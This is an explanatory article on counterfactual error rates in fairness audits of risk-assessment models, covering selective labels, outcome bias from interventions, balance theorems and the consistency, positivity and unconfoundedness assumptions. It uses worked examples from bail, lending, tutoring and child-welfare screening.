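# Counterfactual error rates in fairness audits: why recorded outcomes do not reveal them and how they can be estimated

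## What does a fairness audit measure, and which outcomes are missing from its data?

A risk model is a statistical tool that estimates how likely a bad event is for a particular person, such as a defendant missing a court date, a borrower defaulting or a child coming to harm at home. Courts, banks, hospitals, schools and welfare agencies use these estimates when deciding whom to detain, refuse, treat or investigate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 figure that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions that use risk models in pretrial decisions.

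A fairness audit of a risk model compares how often the model makes mistakes about members of different groups, such as Black and white defendants. For each person, the auditor needs the model's prediction and the outcome that followed. The prediction is usually available, but the outcome often isn't, because somebody has already acted on the case. Defendants jailed by a judge had no chance to commit a new crime outside, and applicants turned down by a bank had no loan to default on. A counterfactual error rate is calculated using the outcome each person would have had under one specified decision, such as release or approval, regardless of the decision that person received.

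### Error rates and equalized odds

Most risk models produce a score, and the institution picks a threshold above which it treats a case as high risk. S = 1 if a person's score passes the threshold, in which case the model "flags" that person, and S = 0 otherwise. Y = 1 if the records show the adverse outcome and Y = 0 if they don't, and A is the person's group. The table sorts an invented group of 1,000 people by flag and recorded outcome.

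| | No adverse outcome (Y = 0) | Adverse outcome (Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged (S = 0) | 630 true negatives | 60 false negatives |
| Flagged (S = 1) | 70 false positives | 240 true positives |

The model flagged 70 of the 700 people who had no adverse outcome, a false positive rate of 10%. It missed 60 of the 300 who did have one, a false negative rate of 20%. For group a, in symbols:

$$\text{FPR} = P(S=1 \mid Y=0, A=a), \qquad \text{FNR} = P(S=0 \mid Y=1, A=a)$$

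Other quantities have similar names but different denominators. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who turn out fine, here 70 of 310, or about 23%. The false positive proportion is the share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags, here 7%. According to Liu and colleagues, outside tests of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. The 67% is a false negative rate, but the 18% is not a false positive rate because its denominator includes patients who had sepsis.

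The usual fairness criterion for these rates is *equalized odds*, from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A model satisfies it if, among people with the same outcome, the flag is statistically independent of the group. When the flag and the outcome are both yes-or-no, this means that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each equal across groups. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalized odds as a replacement for demographic parity, which requires only that the model flag the same share of each group. They objected that an institution can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also noted that when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. A perfect predictor always satisfies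 equalized odds because it makes no errors. They also define a weaker version, *equal opportunity*, which covers only people with the good outcome, such as borrowers who repay. In the notation used here, this requires equal false positive rates.

The check appeals to auditors partly because it requires little information. Hardt and colleagues call their criterion "oblivious" because it depends only on the joint distribution of flag, group and outcome Y, so an outsider can check it without seeing the model's inputs or code. With two groups and binary variables, that distribution has eight cells. But the check assumes that Y is the true outcome and that the auditor has it for a representative sample of the people the model will score. A bank's loan book and a court's file of past defendants don't meet that condition.

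### Potential outcomes and the baseline decision

Let D be the past decision, with D = 1 for an intervention such as detention and D = 0 for the alternative. Each person has two *potential outcomes*: $Y^0$ under D = 0 and $Y^1$ under D = 1. The records contain $Y^0$ for people who received D = 0 and $Y^1$ for people who received D = 1. Each person's other potential outcome is never observed, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. Treating the recorded outcome as the potential outcome under the decision received is itself an assumption, called consistency. Recovering the counterfactual rates requires two more assumptions, positivity and unconfoundedness.

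D = 0 is the *baseline decision*, the one under which the institution wants to know the risk. Coston, Mishler and colleagues observe in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2020) that most settings have a natural baseline, often the decision not to intervene, such as not assigning a student a tutor or not investigating a family. In lending, however, the baseline is granting the loan, because only borrowers can default.

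An audit needs to state its baseline exactly, and "release" may be too vague. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studies bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the arrestee go without a deposit. The signature bond is the baseline. But some people pay cash bail and go home, while others stay in jail despite a signature bond because another authority has asked the jail to hold them. Risk "if given a signature bond" and risk "if actually at liberty" are therefore different quantities, and an audit could get different error rates for them.

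One reason to judge a model on $Y^0$ alone and ignore $Y^1$ is that many tools are designed to predict $Y^0$. The score in the Dane County study, for example, predicts how an arrestee would behave on a signature bond. Another reason is that the rules staff work under can require them to act regardless of $Y^1$. Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, point out that child-welfare call screeners must send a case for investigation whenever a child is in apparent danger, however likely or unlikely the investigation is to help.

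Error rates built on $Y^0$ do not distinguish people whom an intervention would help from people it would not, which Ben-Michael and colleagues list as a limitation of their own framework. Consider two defendants who would both commit a new crime if released. Under the stricter decision, one would not offend ($Y^0=1$, $Y^1=0$) and the other still would ($Y^0=1$, $Y^1=1$). These error rates count a flag on either defendant as correct, although intervening prevents a crime only in the first case. They are the wrong rates to audit for an agency that wants to find the people it can help most rather than the people most at risk.

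### The counterfactual error rates

With the baseline settled, the definitions follow by putting $Y^0$ where Y stood. Mishler and colleagues define, for each group a:

$$\text{cFPR} = P(S=1 \mid Y^0=0, A=a), \qquad \text{cFNR} = P(S=0 \mid Y^0=1, A=a)$$

The *counterfactual false positive rate* is the share that the model flags among group members who would have no adverse outcome under the baseline decision. In the bail case, it is the chance that the model labels as high risk a defendant who would not reoffend if released. The *counterfactual false negative rate* is the share that the model does not flag among group members who would have an adverse outcome under the baseline decision.

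*Counterfactual equalized odds* holds when every group has the same cFPR and the same cFNR. An audit would normally report two gaps between groups, one in cFPR and one in cFNR. Mishler and colleagues call a model approximately fair if each gap is below a tolerance that the designers choose. They use a tolerance because requiring exact equality can reduce accuracy so much that the model is no longer useful.

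The rows of the two-by-two table stay the same, but the columns now depend on $Y^0$. The auditor knows everyone's flag and can put each person in the right row. However, the records contain $Y^0$ only for people who received the baseline decision, so the auditor can't tell which column anyone else belongs in.

### Two shapes of data

Data have *selective labels* when outcomes are missing after certain decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning for small loans. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions, and repayment data existed only for the loans they approved. D'Amour could check the model when it would have refused a loan that an officer approved, because the records showed whether the borrower defaulted,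 but not when it would have approved a loan that an officer refused, because that loan was never made. The auditor can place each refused applicant in a row of the table but not in a column, so the counts in all four cells are uncertain.

Bail has the same structure when the stricter decision is detention. The missing outcomes can be harder to spot, because a database may show "no new arrest" for a person who spent the whole period in jail. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as the true label multiplied by an indicator for whether the label was available, so every missing outcome appears as a zero and can be distinguished from a good outcome only by looking at the decision.

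In tutoring and child welfare, by contrast, the agency has an outcome for everyone, but the intervention has changed some of those outcomes. A student who would fail an exam without help might get a tutor and pass, so the recorded outcome is $Y = 0$ while $Y^0 = 1$. If the model flagged that student, an audit against recorded outcomes counts the flag as a false positive, even though the model was right about what would have happened without the tutor. Coston and colleagues studied more than 30,000 calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using as their outcome whether the hotline received another referral within six months. The county can observe this whether or not it investigated the first call, so no outcomes are blank. For investigated families, however, the recorded outcome is $Y^1$, the outcome after an investigation, and the investigation may have lowered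 the risk.

In both cases, $Y^0$ is missing for everyone who received the intervention. For refused loans, the auditor has no outcome from which to infer it. For tutored students, the auditor has the outcome with tutoring, which can carry some information about $Y^0$. If tutoring never causes a student to fail, then a tutored student who failed would also have failed without the tutor, so $Y^0$ is known for that student.

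The decision that reveals the label also differs by field. Release reveals it in bail and approval reveals it in lending, so in both fields only people who received the baseline decision have labels. In fraud detection, only the D = 1 cases have labels. A tax return is fraudulent or honest before anyone looks at it, but the authority learns which only by investigating. Medical testing is similar, since a patient has the disease or doesn't before the doctor orders the test. An auditor who applies a formula from the bail literature to a fraud model has to swap the roles of the two decisions first.

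Even within one agency, the pattern of missing data can depend on which outcome the auditor picks. Earlier work on hotline screening used placement of the child outside the home as the adverse event. Coston and colleagues switched to re-referral because placement is observed only for cases under investigation, so placement data cannot show the risk to a child whose case nobody investigates.

### Where the definitions came from

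The term "selective labels" dates from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), in which Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues asked how to compare a model's predictions with the decisions of human judges. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge grants bail, and the defendants whom judges release are not a random sample of all defendants. The paper dealt with predictive performance, and its summary of the problem does not compare groups. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) added that some people may have had no chance of receiving the baseline decision, as when the law makes an offender ineligible for bail.

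Coston and colleagues applied the idea to data in which everyone has an outcome but the intervention has changed some of those outcomes. They defined counterfactual versions of the standard performance measures, including the true and false positive rates, and argued that any fairness measure involving the outcome should likewise be based on $Y^0$. Mishler and two other members of the group then wrote a 2021 paper that set out the group error rates in the form given above. It also addressed how to build a model that satisfies fairness criteria based on those rates, a question the earlier paper had left open.

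### A different counterfactual: changing the person's race or sex

The counterfactual here is what would have happened to the same person had the judge or caseworker made a different decision, D. The better-known phrase "counterfactual fairness" concerns a change in the person's demographic group, A, rather than in D. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group.

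Computing such a counterfactual requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how a person's race, for example, and unobserved background factors influence their other characteristics. The analyst infers the background factors from the person's actual data, changes the person's race in the equations, and recomputes the other characteristics and the resulting prediction. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than other drivers. An insurer that sets prices by car color alone therefore charges members of that race more on average. Changing a driver's race in the causal model can change the color of the car and therefore the price, so the pricing is unfair under this definition.

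Coston and colleagues give two reasons for not using this notion in risk assessment. The first is technical. Estimating it requires either dropping important predictors such as prior history or specifying the complete causal model, which they did not know enough to do. Kusner and colleagues' results suggest why this difficulty arises. The most straightforward way to guarantee their condition is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not influence, and it is hard to argue that race has no influence on a criminal record.

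Coston and colleagues put more weight on the practical reason. For example, a girl may be at high risk of failing because parents and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. An assessment that treats her as though she had been male all along would rate her risk as low, and she would get no tutor because her risk came from discrimination. Mishler and colleagues likewise argue that in child welfare, it would be inappropriate to screen a call based on the danger the child would face if the child had been of another race from birth. They also note a dispute over whether a counterfactual about someone's race is meaningful.

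The practical argument is convincing when a flag brings help, but it looks weaker when a flag brings detention. If discrimination raised a defendant's real chance of offending, assessing that defendant as though the discrimination had never happened would tend to favor release, and it is less obvious that this would be a mistake. The decision-based rates do not adjust for such discrimination, because they take $Y^0$ as given, whatever history produced it. Kusner and colleagues raise this concern with the example of a borrower who defaults after a prejudiced employer refuses to hire them. The default is real, so a model that predicts it correctly makes no error as measured by cFPR and cFNR.

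The two literatures also share vocabulary. *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) uses the phrase "counterfactual error rates" for quantities that change the person's race. It splits the gap in ordinary error rates between two groups into a part due directly to race, a part that runs through characteristics race influences, such as prior convictions, and a part due to other associations between race and the prediction. The outcome in its formulas is the recorded Y. This usage is still current. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) audits COMPAS, a recidivism score used in US courts, by hypothetically changing defendants' race, age and sex. A reader who meets a "counterfactual" error rate in an audit therefore has to check whether the auditor changed the decision or the person's group.

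## Why do recorded outcomes give the wrong error rates?

An auditor who lacks $Y^0$ for part of the population usually relies on the recorded outcomes. Using the recorded outcome $Y$ for everyone gives the *observed error rate*. Dropping everyone who received the intervention and keeping only people with a recorded $Y^0$ gives the *complete-case error rate*. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) explain in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that the first approach brings outcome bias, because the intervention can change $Y$, and that the second may bring selection bias, because institutions often don't choose at random whom to treat. Either bias can make a fair model look unfair or an unfair one look fair.

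### Tutoring: the intervention changes the outcome

Mishler and colleagues describe a school district that assigns tutors to students it believes are at risk of failing. In group 0, the minority, 40% of students would fail without a tutor, and the district tutors 60% of those students. In group 1, 20% would fail without a tutor, and the district tutors 40% of them. Tutoring never causes anyone to fail. The paper lets the effectiveness of tutoring vary; suppose here that it rescues half of the tutored students who would otherwise have failed. Per 1,000 students in each group, the counts are:

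| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor ($Y^0=1$) | 400 | 200 |
| Would fail without a tutor, and got one | 240 | 80 |
| Rescued by the tutor ($Y^0=1$, $Y=0$) | 120 | 40 |
| Recorded failures ($Y=1$) | 280 | 160 |
| Recorded passes ($Y=0$) | 720 | 840 |

A flag that equals $Y^0$ exactly picks out every student who would fail without a tutor and nobody else, so its cFPR and cFNR are zero in both groups. But an audit against recorded outcomes counts the 120 rescued students in group 0 as false positives, because they were flagged and passed. The observed false positive rate is therefore 120/720, or 16.7%, in group 0 and 40/840, or 4.8%, in group 1. The auditor would report that the model wrongly flags group 0 students 3.5 times as often as group 1 students, even though every student counted as a false positive would have failed without a tutor.

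For a perfect flag, the observed false positive rate has a simple formula. Let n be the share of the group that would fail untutored, o the share of those students who get a tutor, and e the share of those tutored students whom the tutor rescues. Then:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{n\,o\,e}{1-n+n\,o\,e}$$

If the tutors are useless (e = 0), the rate is zero, as it should be. Otherwise, a difference between the groups in any of the three quantities can make their rates differ. This can happen even when the district treats both groups equally. If o and e were both 0.5 in both groups, the rates would still be 14.3% and 5.9%, because more students in group 0 need help. Coston and colleagues give an example in which only e differs. A school assigns a tutor without regard to gender, but the tutor is effective only with boys. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring then has a higher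 observed false positive rate for boys.

The formula also implies that an observed error rate depends partly on the past policy. The same flag, applied to the same students in a district with no tutors, would have an observed false positive rate of zero.

Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, warn that a standard audit could also pass a model that discriminates when doctors treat one group more often or the treatment works better in that group. Mishler and colleagues calculate an example of this kind, using a flag that satisfies ordinary equalized odds, with an observed false positive rate of 10% and an observed false negative rate of 20% in both groups.

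In group 0, this flag catches 224 (80%) of the 280 recorded failures. The 120 rescued students also needed a tutor, but their records show a pass, so the flag catches only 12 (10%) of them. In total, it catches 236 of the 400 students who would fail without a tutor, a counterfactual true positive rate of 59%. In group 1, it catches 128 of the recorded failures and 4 of the rescued students, or 132 of 200 (66%). The cFNRs are therefore 41% and 34%, although the observed rates are identical.

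This calculation assumes that S is independent of $Y^0$ given A and Y. This means that among students in the same group who passed, those who were rescued and those who would have passed anyway are equally likely to have been flagged. Mishler and colleagues say this would hold, for example, when the flag is a high-quality predictor of Y. The assumption is strong, since rescued students probably resemble the students who failed. Without it, the same observed rates are compatible with a counterfactual true positive rate anywhere from 0.56 to 0.74 in group 0 and from 0.64 to 0.84 in group 1. These ranges overlap, so the two groups could have equal counterfactual rates. Equal observed rates can hide a gap in the counterfactual rates, but the size of the gap calculated here depends on the assumption.

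Under the assumption, the gap grows as tutoring becomes more effective. The counterfactual true positive rate is 0.8 − 0.42e in group 0 and 0.8 − 0.28e in group 1, so the difference reaches 14 percentage points when tutoring always works. Mishler and colleagues also ask what would happen if the district tutored all flagged students and no others. At e = 0.5, the share of students in need who get a tutor would rise from 40% to 66% in group 1 but fall from 60% to 59% in group 0, even though group 0 has the greater need and the model passes the standard audit. The group 0 share would fall further if tutoring worked better. The comparison slightly favors the district's earlier practice, which used 420 tutors per 1,000 group 0 students, including 180 for students who would have passed anyway. Tutoring only flagged students would use 296.

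Outcome bias can also lead an institution to buy the wrong model. Chen and colleagues study this using AUROC, a common measure of how well a model ranks people by risk. Even in a randomized trial, where the treated and untreated people are alike and there is no selection bias, averaging a model's AUROC over the two arms gives a biased figure. They prove that this average can be higher for the worse of two models only when the worse model's scores correlate more strongly with the intervention's effect on the outcome. For an intervention that lowers risk, such a model gives relatively high scores to the people who benefit least. Those people still have bad outcomes after treatment, so their high scores raise the model's AUROC.

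### Bail: the outcome is missing

Dropping the treated cases avoids outcome bias, and for bail there may be no alternative. The following invented example has two groups of 1,000 defendants, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new offence | 450 (90 flagged) | 700 (140 flagged) |
| Released, new offence | 150 (90 flagged) | 200 (120 flagged) |
| Detained, outcome on release unknown | 400 (300 flagged) | 100 (80 flagged) |

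Among released defendants, the model wrongly flagged 90 of 450 in group A and 140 of 700 in group B, so the complete-case false positive rate is 20% in both. It missed 60 of 150 in group A and 80 of 200 in group B, so the complete-case false negative rate is 40% in both. By this measure, the model satisfies equalized odds exactly.

But the calculation leaves out detainees, who make up 40% of group A and only 10% of group B, and who differ from the defendants who were released. In group A, the model flagged 75% of detainees and 30% of released defendants. The true error rates therefore depend heavily on what the 400 missing people would have done if released.

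Suppose that none of group A's detainees would have offended if released. Then 850 people in the group have $Y^0=0$, the model flagged 390 of them, and the cFPR is 45.9%. If instead every detainee would have offended, only the 450 released non-offenders have $Y^0=0$, the model flagged 90 of them, and the cFPR is 20%. The cFNR also changes, from 40% in the first case to 160/550, or 29.1%, in the second.

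Both suppositions fit the court's records perfectly. They imply the same releases, the same flags and the same offences among released defendants, and they differ only in events that never took place. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the court could process a million defendants in the same way and still be unable to tell the two situations apart. In statistical terms, the data do not identify the cFPR. (Nor are 20% and 45.9% the limits, since cases in which only some detainees would have offended can push the rate outside that interval.)

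Group B's rate is less uncertain because fewer of its outcomes are missing. Under the same two assumptions, its cFPR is 27.5% or 20%. If no detainee in either group would have offended, the model wrongly flags 45.9% of harmless defendants in group A and 27.5% in group B, a gap of 18 percentage points where the complete-case analysis shows none.

An auditor who takes a jailed defendant's "no new arrest" entry at face value adopts one of these suppositions, but may not notice. The observed false positive rates are then 45.9% and 27.5%. The same file can pass the audit or show a serious disparity, depending on how the auditor treats the jailed defendants. If jailed defendants would instead have behaved like released defendants in the same group with the same flag, the rates would be about 35% and 24%, but the file can't confirm that assumption either.

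A complete-case false positive rate equals the cFPR when, among people with $Y^0=0$, the past decision was unrelated to the flag. This is unlikely if judges saw the flag or the facts behind it. In the extreme case where judges detain everyone the model flags and release everyone else, no released defendant has a flag, so the complete-case false positive rate is 0% and the false negative rate is 100% in every group, regardless of how the model performs. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove the corresponding result for lending, that a bank auditing its own approval rule using only the applicants it approved will always find an equal opportunity gap of zero. More generally, they prove for the three fairness measures they study that zero disparity among accepted people does not guarantee zero disparity in the population.

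The direction of the bias is hard to predict. In child welfare, Coston and colleagues note, call screeners are more likely to investigate when the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse. These cases also have the most information on file, so a model may predict risk more accurately for them than for the uninvestigated cases that a complete-case audit would use. Liu and colleagues cite research in which tests on approved applicants systematically mismeasured both the accuracy and the fairness of lending algorithms for all applicants.

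Auditors can try to fix this by predicting the missing outcomes and then auditing the completed data. Valdrighi and colleagues show how this affects equal opportunity, measured as the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank approves. Each group's measured share is its true share multiplied by a factor that depends on the group's refusal rate times the average prediction error among its refused applicants. If that average error is the same for two otherwise similar groups, the measured share is therefore more distorted for the group that the bank refused more often. The auditor can't check the size of this prediction error directly.

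Estimating the correct error rates requires something that the records lack, either an assumption or new information. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) adds new information to evaluate predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest, where some patients' recovery outcomes can never be observed. It applies standard measures to the patients whose outcome is certain and relies on experts' guesses for the rest. These guesses may be wrong, but they provide some information about the patients whom a complete-case evaluation ignores.

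### When do equal observed rates imply equal counterfactual rates?

One might hope that the biases in observed rates at least cancel when an auditor compares two groups. Coston and colleagues worked out exactly when this happens. Their theorem on equalized odds starts from the fact that everyone with a recorded outcome y either received the intervention or did not. For group a, the share of these people whom the model flags is therefore a sum of two parts:

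$$P(S=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = u_a(y) + r_a(y)\,w_a(y)$$

Here $u_a(y) = P(S=1, D=1 \mid Y=y, A=a)$ is the part that comes from people who received the intervention. In the second part, $r_a(y) = P(S=1 \mid Y^0=y, A=a)$ is the counterfactual rate that the auditor wants: the cFPR when y = 0, and one minus the cFNR when y = 1. The weight $w_a(y)$ converts it into a share of the people with recorded outcome y:

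$$w_a(y) = P(D=0 \mid S=1, Y^0=y, A=a)\,\frac{P(Y^0=y \mid A=a)}{P(Y=y \mid A=a)}$$

Suppose the left-hand side of the first equation is the same in every group, so that the model satisfies observed equalized odds. The theorem states that the counterfactual rates are then equal if and only if a balance condition holds. Writing u, r and w without a subscript for the same quantities in the whole population, the condition for every group and for both values of y is:

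$$u(y) - u_a(y) = r(y)\,\big[w_a(y) - w(y)\big]$$

The left side of the equation is how far a group falls short of the population in flagged people who received the intervention. The right side is how much the group's weight on untreated people offsets that shortfall. The two sides must be equal both among people with a recorded adverse outcome and among people without one. In the tutoring example, tutored students make up 43% of recorded failures in group 0 and 25% in group 1. The rest of the equation doesn't offset this difference, so the groups' true positive rates differ (0.59 and 0.66) even though their observed rates are equal.

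Coston and colleagues also give a set of independence conditions that would guarantee balance. The groups must have the same rate of recorded adverse outcomes and the same rate of adverse outcomes under the baseline decision. Among people with the same flag and the same $Y^0$, the institution must intervene equally often in each group. The flag, the decision and $Y^1$ must also have the same joint distribution in each group, so the model must flag every group at the same rate. An audit would find little disparity between groups that met all these conditions.

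The conditions fail if an institution treats one race more readily than another at the same level of risk, and Coston and colleagues cite research suggesting that this happens in child welfare and criminal justice. Even without such discrimination, the conditions fail if outcomes under the intervention differ by group. The balance condition could still hold by coincidence, but Coston and colleagues find no reason to expect this in any real setting. They prove similar theorems for two other fairness criteria, one concerning *base rates* (how often the adverse outcome occurs in each group) and the other concerning *predictive parity*, which requires that people with the same flag have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group.

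The proofs assume consistency and that some probabilities are nonzero. They don't assume that the auditor has measured everything that influenced past decisions, so better covariates wouldn't make observed parity imply counterfactual parity. However, the theorems cover only exact equality, so they can't be used to determine how large a gap results when a model violates the balance condition slightly.

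### Correcting a model with the wrong rates

The size of the gap matters most when designers adjust a model until its observed rates are equal. Coston and colleagues tested this on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew both potential outcomes. The two groups had the same risk, with 40% of cases in each having an adverse outcome under the baseline decision, and the intervention cut each person's risk by 90%. The groups differed only in how often the institution intervened, which was in 71% of cases in group 1 and 40% in group 0.

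They began with a model trained to predict $Y^0$ and applied an existing method that adjusts its scores to equalize observed *generalized* error rates. These rates use the score instead of a yes-or-no flag. The generalized false positive rate is the average score among people without the adverse outcome, and the generalized false negative rate is the average of one minus the score among people with it.

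| Generalized rates | Group 1 FNR | Group 0 FNR | Group 1 FPR | Group 0 FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, before adjustment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Observed, before adjustment | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Observed, after adjustment | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Counterfactual, after adjustment | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The model was already fair in the counterfactual sense. The adjustment removed an observed gap of two points in the false negative rate but created counterfactual gaps of six points in the false negative rate and four in the false positive rate, with both rates higher in group 0. Because the intervention is beneficial in this simulation, the higher false negative rate means that the group that had been getting less help would now be more likely to be overlooked.

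These numbers depend on a very powerful intervention. When Coston and colleagues reran the simulation with an intervention that cut risk by 70%, keeping the same bias in who received it, the counterfactual gaps after adjustment shrank to one point each. Equalizing observed rates can do real damage, but it may do little when an institution's interventions have modest effects.

In the same simulated data, a model trained on Y appeared to outperform one trained on $Y^0$ when both were evaluated against recorded outcomes, but it performed worse when both were evaluated against the true $Y^0$.

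A similar problem affects models that designers correct using complete cases. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study what happens when a bank equalizes error rates among past borrowers and then applies the model to all applicants. They call the remaining disparity *residual unfairness* and prove that, under certain conditions, it disadvantages the same group as the old policy did.

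Suppose the bank used to approve applicants from group b only if they had excellent credit scores, but approved applicants from group a with middling ones. Among past borrowers who repaid, those from group b then have unusually high scores. The designer chooses a cutoff for each group so that the model would wrongly refuse 10% of the borrowers on file who repaid. For group b, this cutoff is too high, because many creditworthy people in the group have middling scores and aren't on file, since the bank never lent to them. When the model is applied to all applicants, it refuses far more than 10% of the creditworthy ones in group b.

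Because the correction equalizes the recorded rates, the remaining gap in cFPR equals the difference between the groups in how far the recorded rate is from the cFPR. Kallus and Zhou say that the group whose good members faced stricter screening received less "benefit of the doubt". Their strongest theorem assumes that good members of one group have lower scores in the recorded data than in the full population, while good members of the other group have higher ones. They concede that this assumption may be too strong, because a rational lender picks high scorers from every group. A weaker version requires only that the distortion be larger in one group than in the other across the range of cutoffs in use.

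They illustrate the weaker version with 100,000 simulated loan applicants. Any correction that equalized the approval rate of good borrowers on file, at any level from 58% to 95%, left the underprivileged group worse off in the full population. Screening had not distorted the score, whose relationship to repayment was the same among past borrowers as among all applicants. But error rates are averages over a particular mix of people, and screening changes that mix. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction. If selection into the data depended only on covariates or only on group, the best possible risk score for each group remains valid in the full population, but comparisons of performance between groups may be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about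 how the selection worked.

Kallus and Zhou also used real data from New York's stop-and-frisk program, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. As in fraud detection, the label is known only for people who were subject to the intervention. The researchers trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among people who had been stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the data to match the city's population by race and police precinct. The estimated rate stayed at 11% for white non-Hispanic residents but rose to 14% for Black residents, 15% for Black Hispanic residents and 20% for white Hispanic residents. When they equalized both error rates instead of one, the model wrongly targeted 14% of innocent people in every group in the stop data, but the estimated citywide rate ranged from 15% for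 white non-Hispanic residents to 22% for white Hispanic residents.

The reweighting assumes that within each race and precinct, the people police stopped are like the general population on every other recorded feature, including the officers' reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, since suspicion is supposed to be why police stop one person and not another. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of what the model would do for New York's residents, but they show how a correction that looks exact in the screened data can fail when the mix of people changes.

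## Under what assumptions can the counterfactual rates be recovered?

The recorded data *identify* the cFPR and cFNR, meaning they determine both rates exactly, if three assumptions hold: consistency, positivity and unconfoundedness. Mishler and colleagues state the assumptions in terms of the group A, the flag S and covariates X, such as a defendant's age, charge and criminal record.

### Consistency

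$$Y = D\,Y^1 + (1-D)\,Y^0$$

The recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision received. Recovering the counterfactual error rates requires this only for people who received the baseline decision, for whom $Y = Y^0$ must hold.

The assumption fails if the baseline decision can take several forms. The same applicant might repay a loan at 6% interest and default at 20%, so "would default if approved" has no single answer until the auditor specifies the terms. In bail data, it may also be unclear who received the baseline decision. The public COMPAS file from Broward County, Florida, records when defendants entered and left jail but not whether they were free before trial. Mishler and colleagues therefore counted defendants as released if they left jail within three days of arrest. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, since state law generally requires a bail hearing within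 48 hours but some defendants need longer to raise the money.

Consistency also fails if one person's outcome depends on decisions about other people. A defendant might stay out of trouble because a judge jailed their usual accomplice, or a shop might default because the bank refused a loan to its main customer. In child welfare, investigating one child is likely to affect siblings in the same home, and Coston and colleagues gave all children in a family the same value of D. They think it unlikely that opening one case would affect the outcome of another.

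An auditor can't test consistency directly, because nobody's record shows what would have happened to them if other people had received different decisions. But there can be warning signs, such as default rates that vary with the interest rate among similar borrowers. In that case, the auditor should define the baseline more narrowly.

### Positivity

Let π(A, X, S) be the *propensity score*, the probability that a person with those characteristics received the intervention. Positivity requires some δ > 0 such that

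$$\pi(A,X,S) \le 1-\delta$$

for everyone in the audited population. In other words, every kind of person had at least some chance of receiving the baseline decision. The requirement runs in one direction only. Defendants whom judges always release cause no difficulty, because $Y^0$ is on file for all of them.

Laws and fixed rules are the most obvious reason this assumption might fail. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release before trial. The same problem arises when a bank refuses every applicant below a certain credit score or a hotline investigates every call containing a particular allegation.

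Positivity is the only one of the three assumptions that an auditor can check, since it involves only A, X, S and D, which are recorded for everyone. The check becomes harder as the number of covariates grows. The Allegheny County hotline data have more than 1,000 features per call, so hardly any two calls are alike, and the auditor has to rely on a model that predicts the screeners' decisions. Fitting that model is still an ordinary prediction problem, with no missing labels.

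### Unconfoundedness

$$Y^0 \perp D \mid A, X, S$$

Unconfoundedness means that among people with the same group, covariates and flag, the past decision was unrelated to $Y^0$. It implies, for example, that among defendants from one group with the same flag, age, charge and record, those whom judges detained would have offended, if released, as often as those whom judges released. The decision can still depend heavily on the charge or the flag, because the assumption only compares people who match on everything measured.

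This assumption fails when the decision-maker knows something relevant that isn't in the file. A judge might hear from the prosecutor that the defendant threatened a witness, a loan officer might learn in conversation that the applicant is about to lose a job, and a call screener might hear panic in the caller's voice. Information that affected the decision but is unrelated to $Y^0$, such as how full the jail was that day, does not violate the assumption.

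Auditors can't use the data to test unconfoundedness, because the outcomes that would reveal a violation are missing. They have to argue for it from what they know about how the institution makes decisions. Coston and colleagues consider it reasonable for the Allegheny hotline, where the data include the type of allegation and the screeners' ratings of risk and danger, and so capture most of what the screeners used. The case is much weaker for the COMPAS data, where Mishler and colleagues had only sex, age bracket, number of prior crimes and whether the charge was a felony. They say it is difficult to judge whether these variables are enough without consulting subject experts, and they decline to draw strong conclusions about COMPAS. An auditor who doubts the assumption can calculate how much the rates would change if it failed by a given amount.

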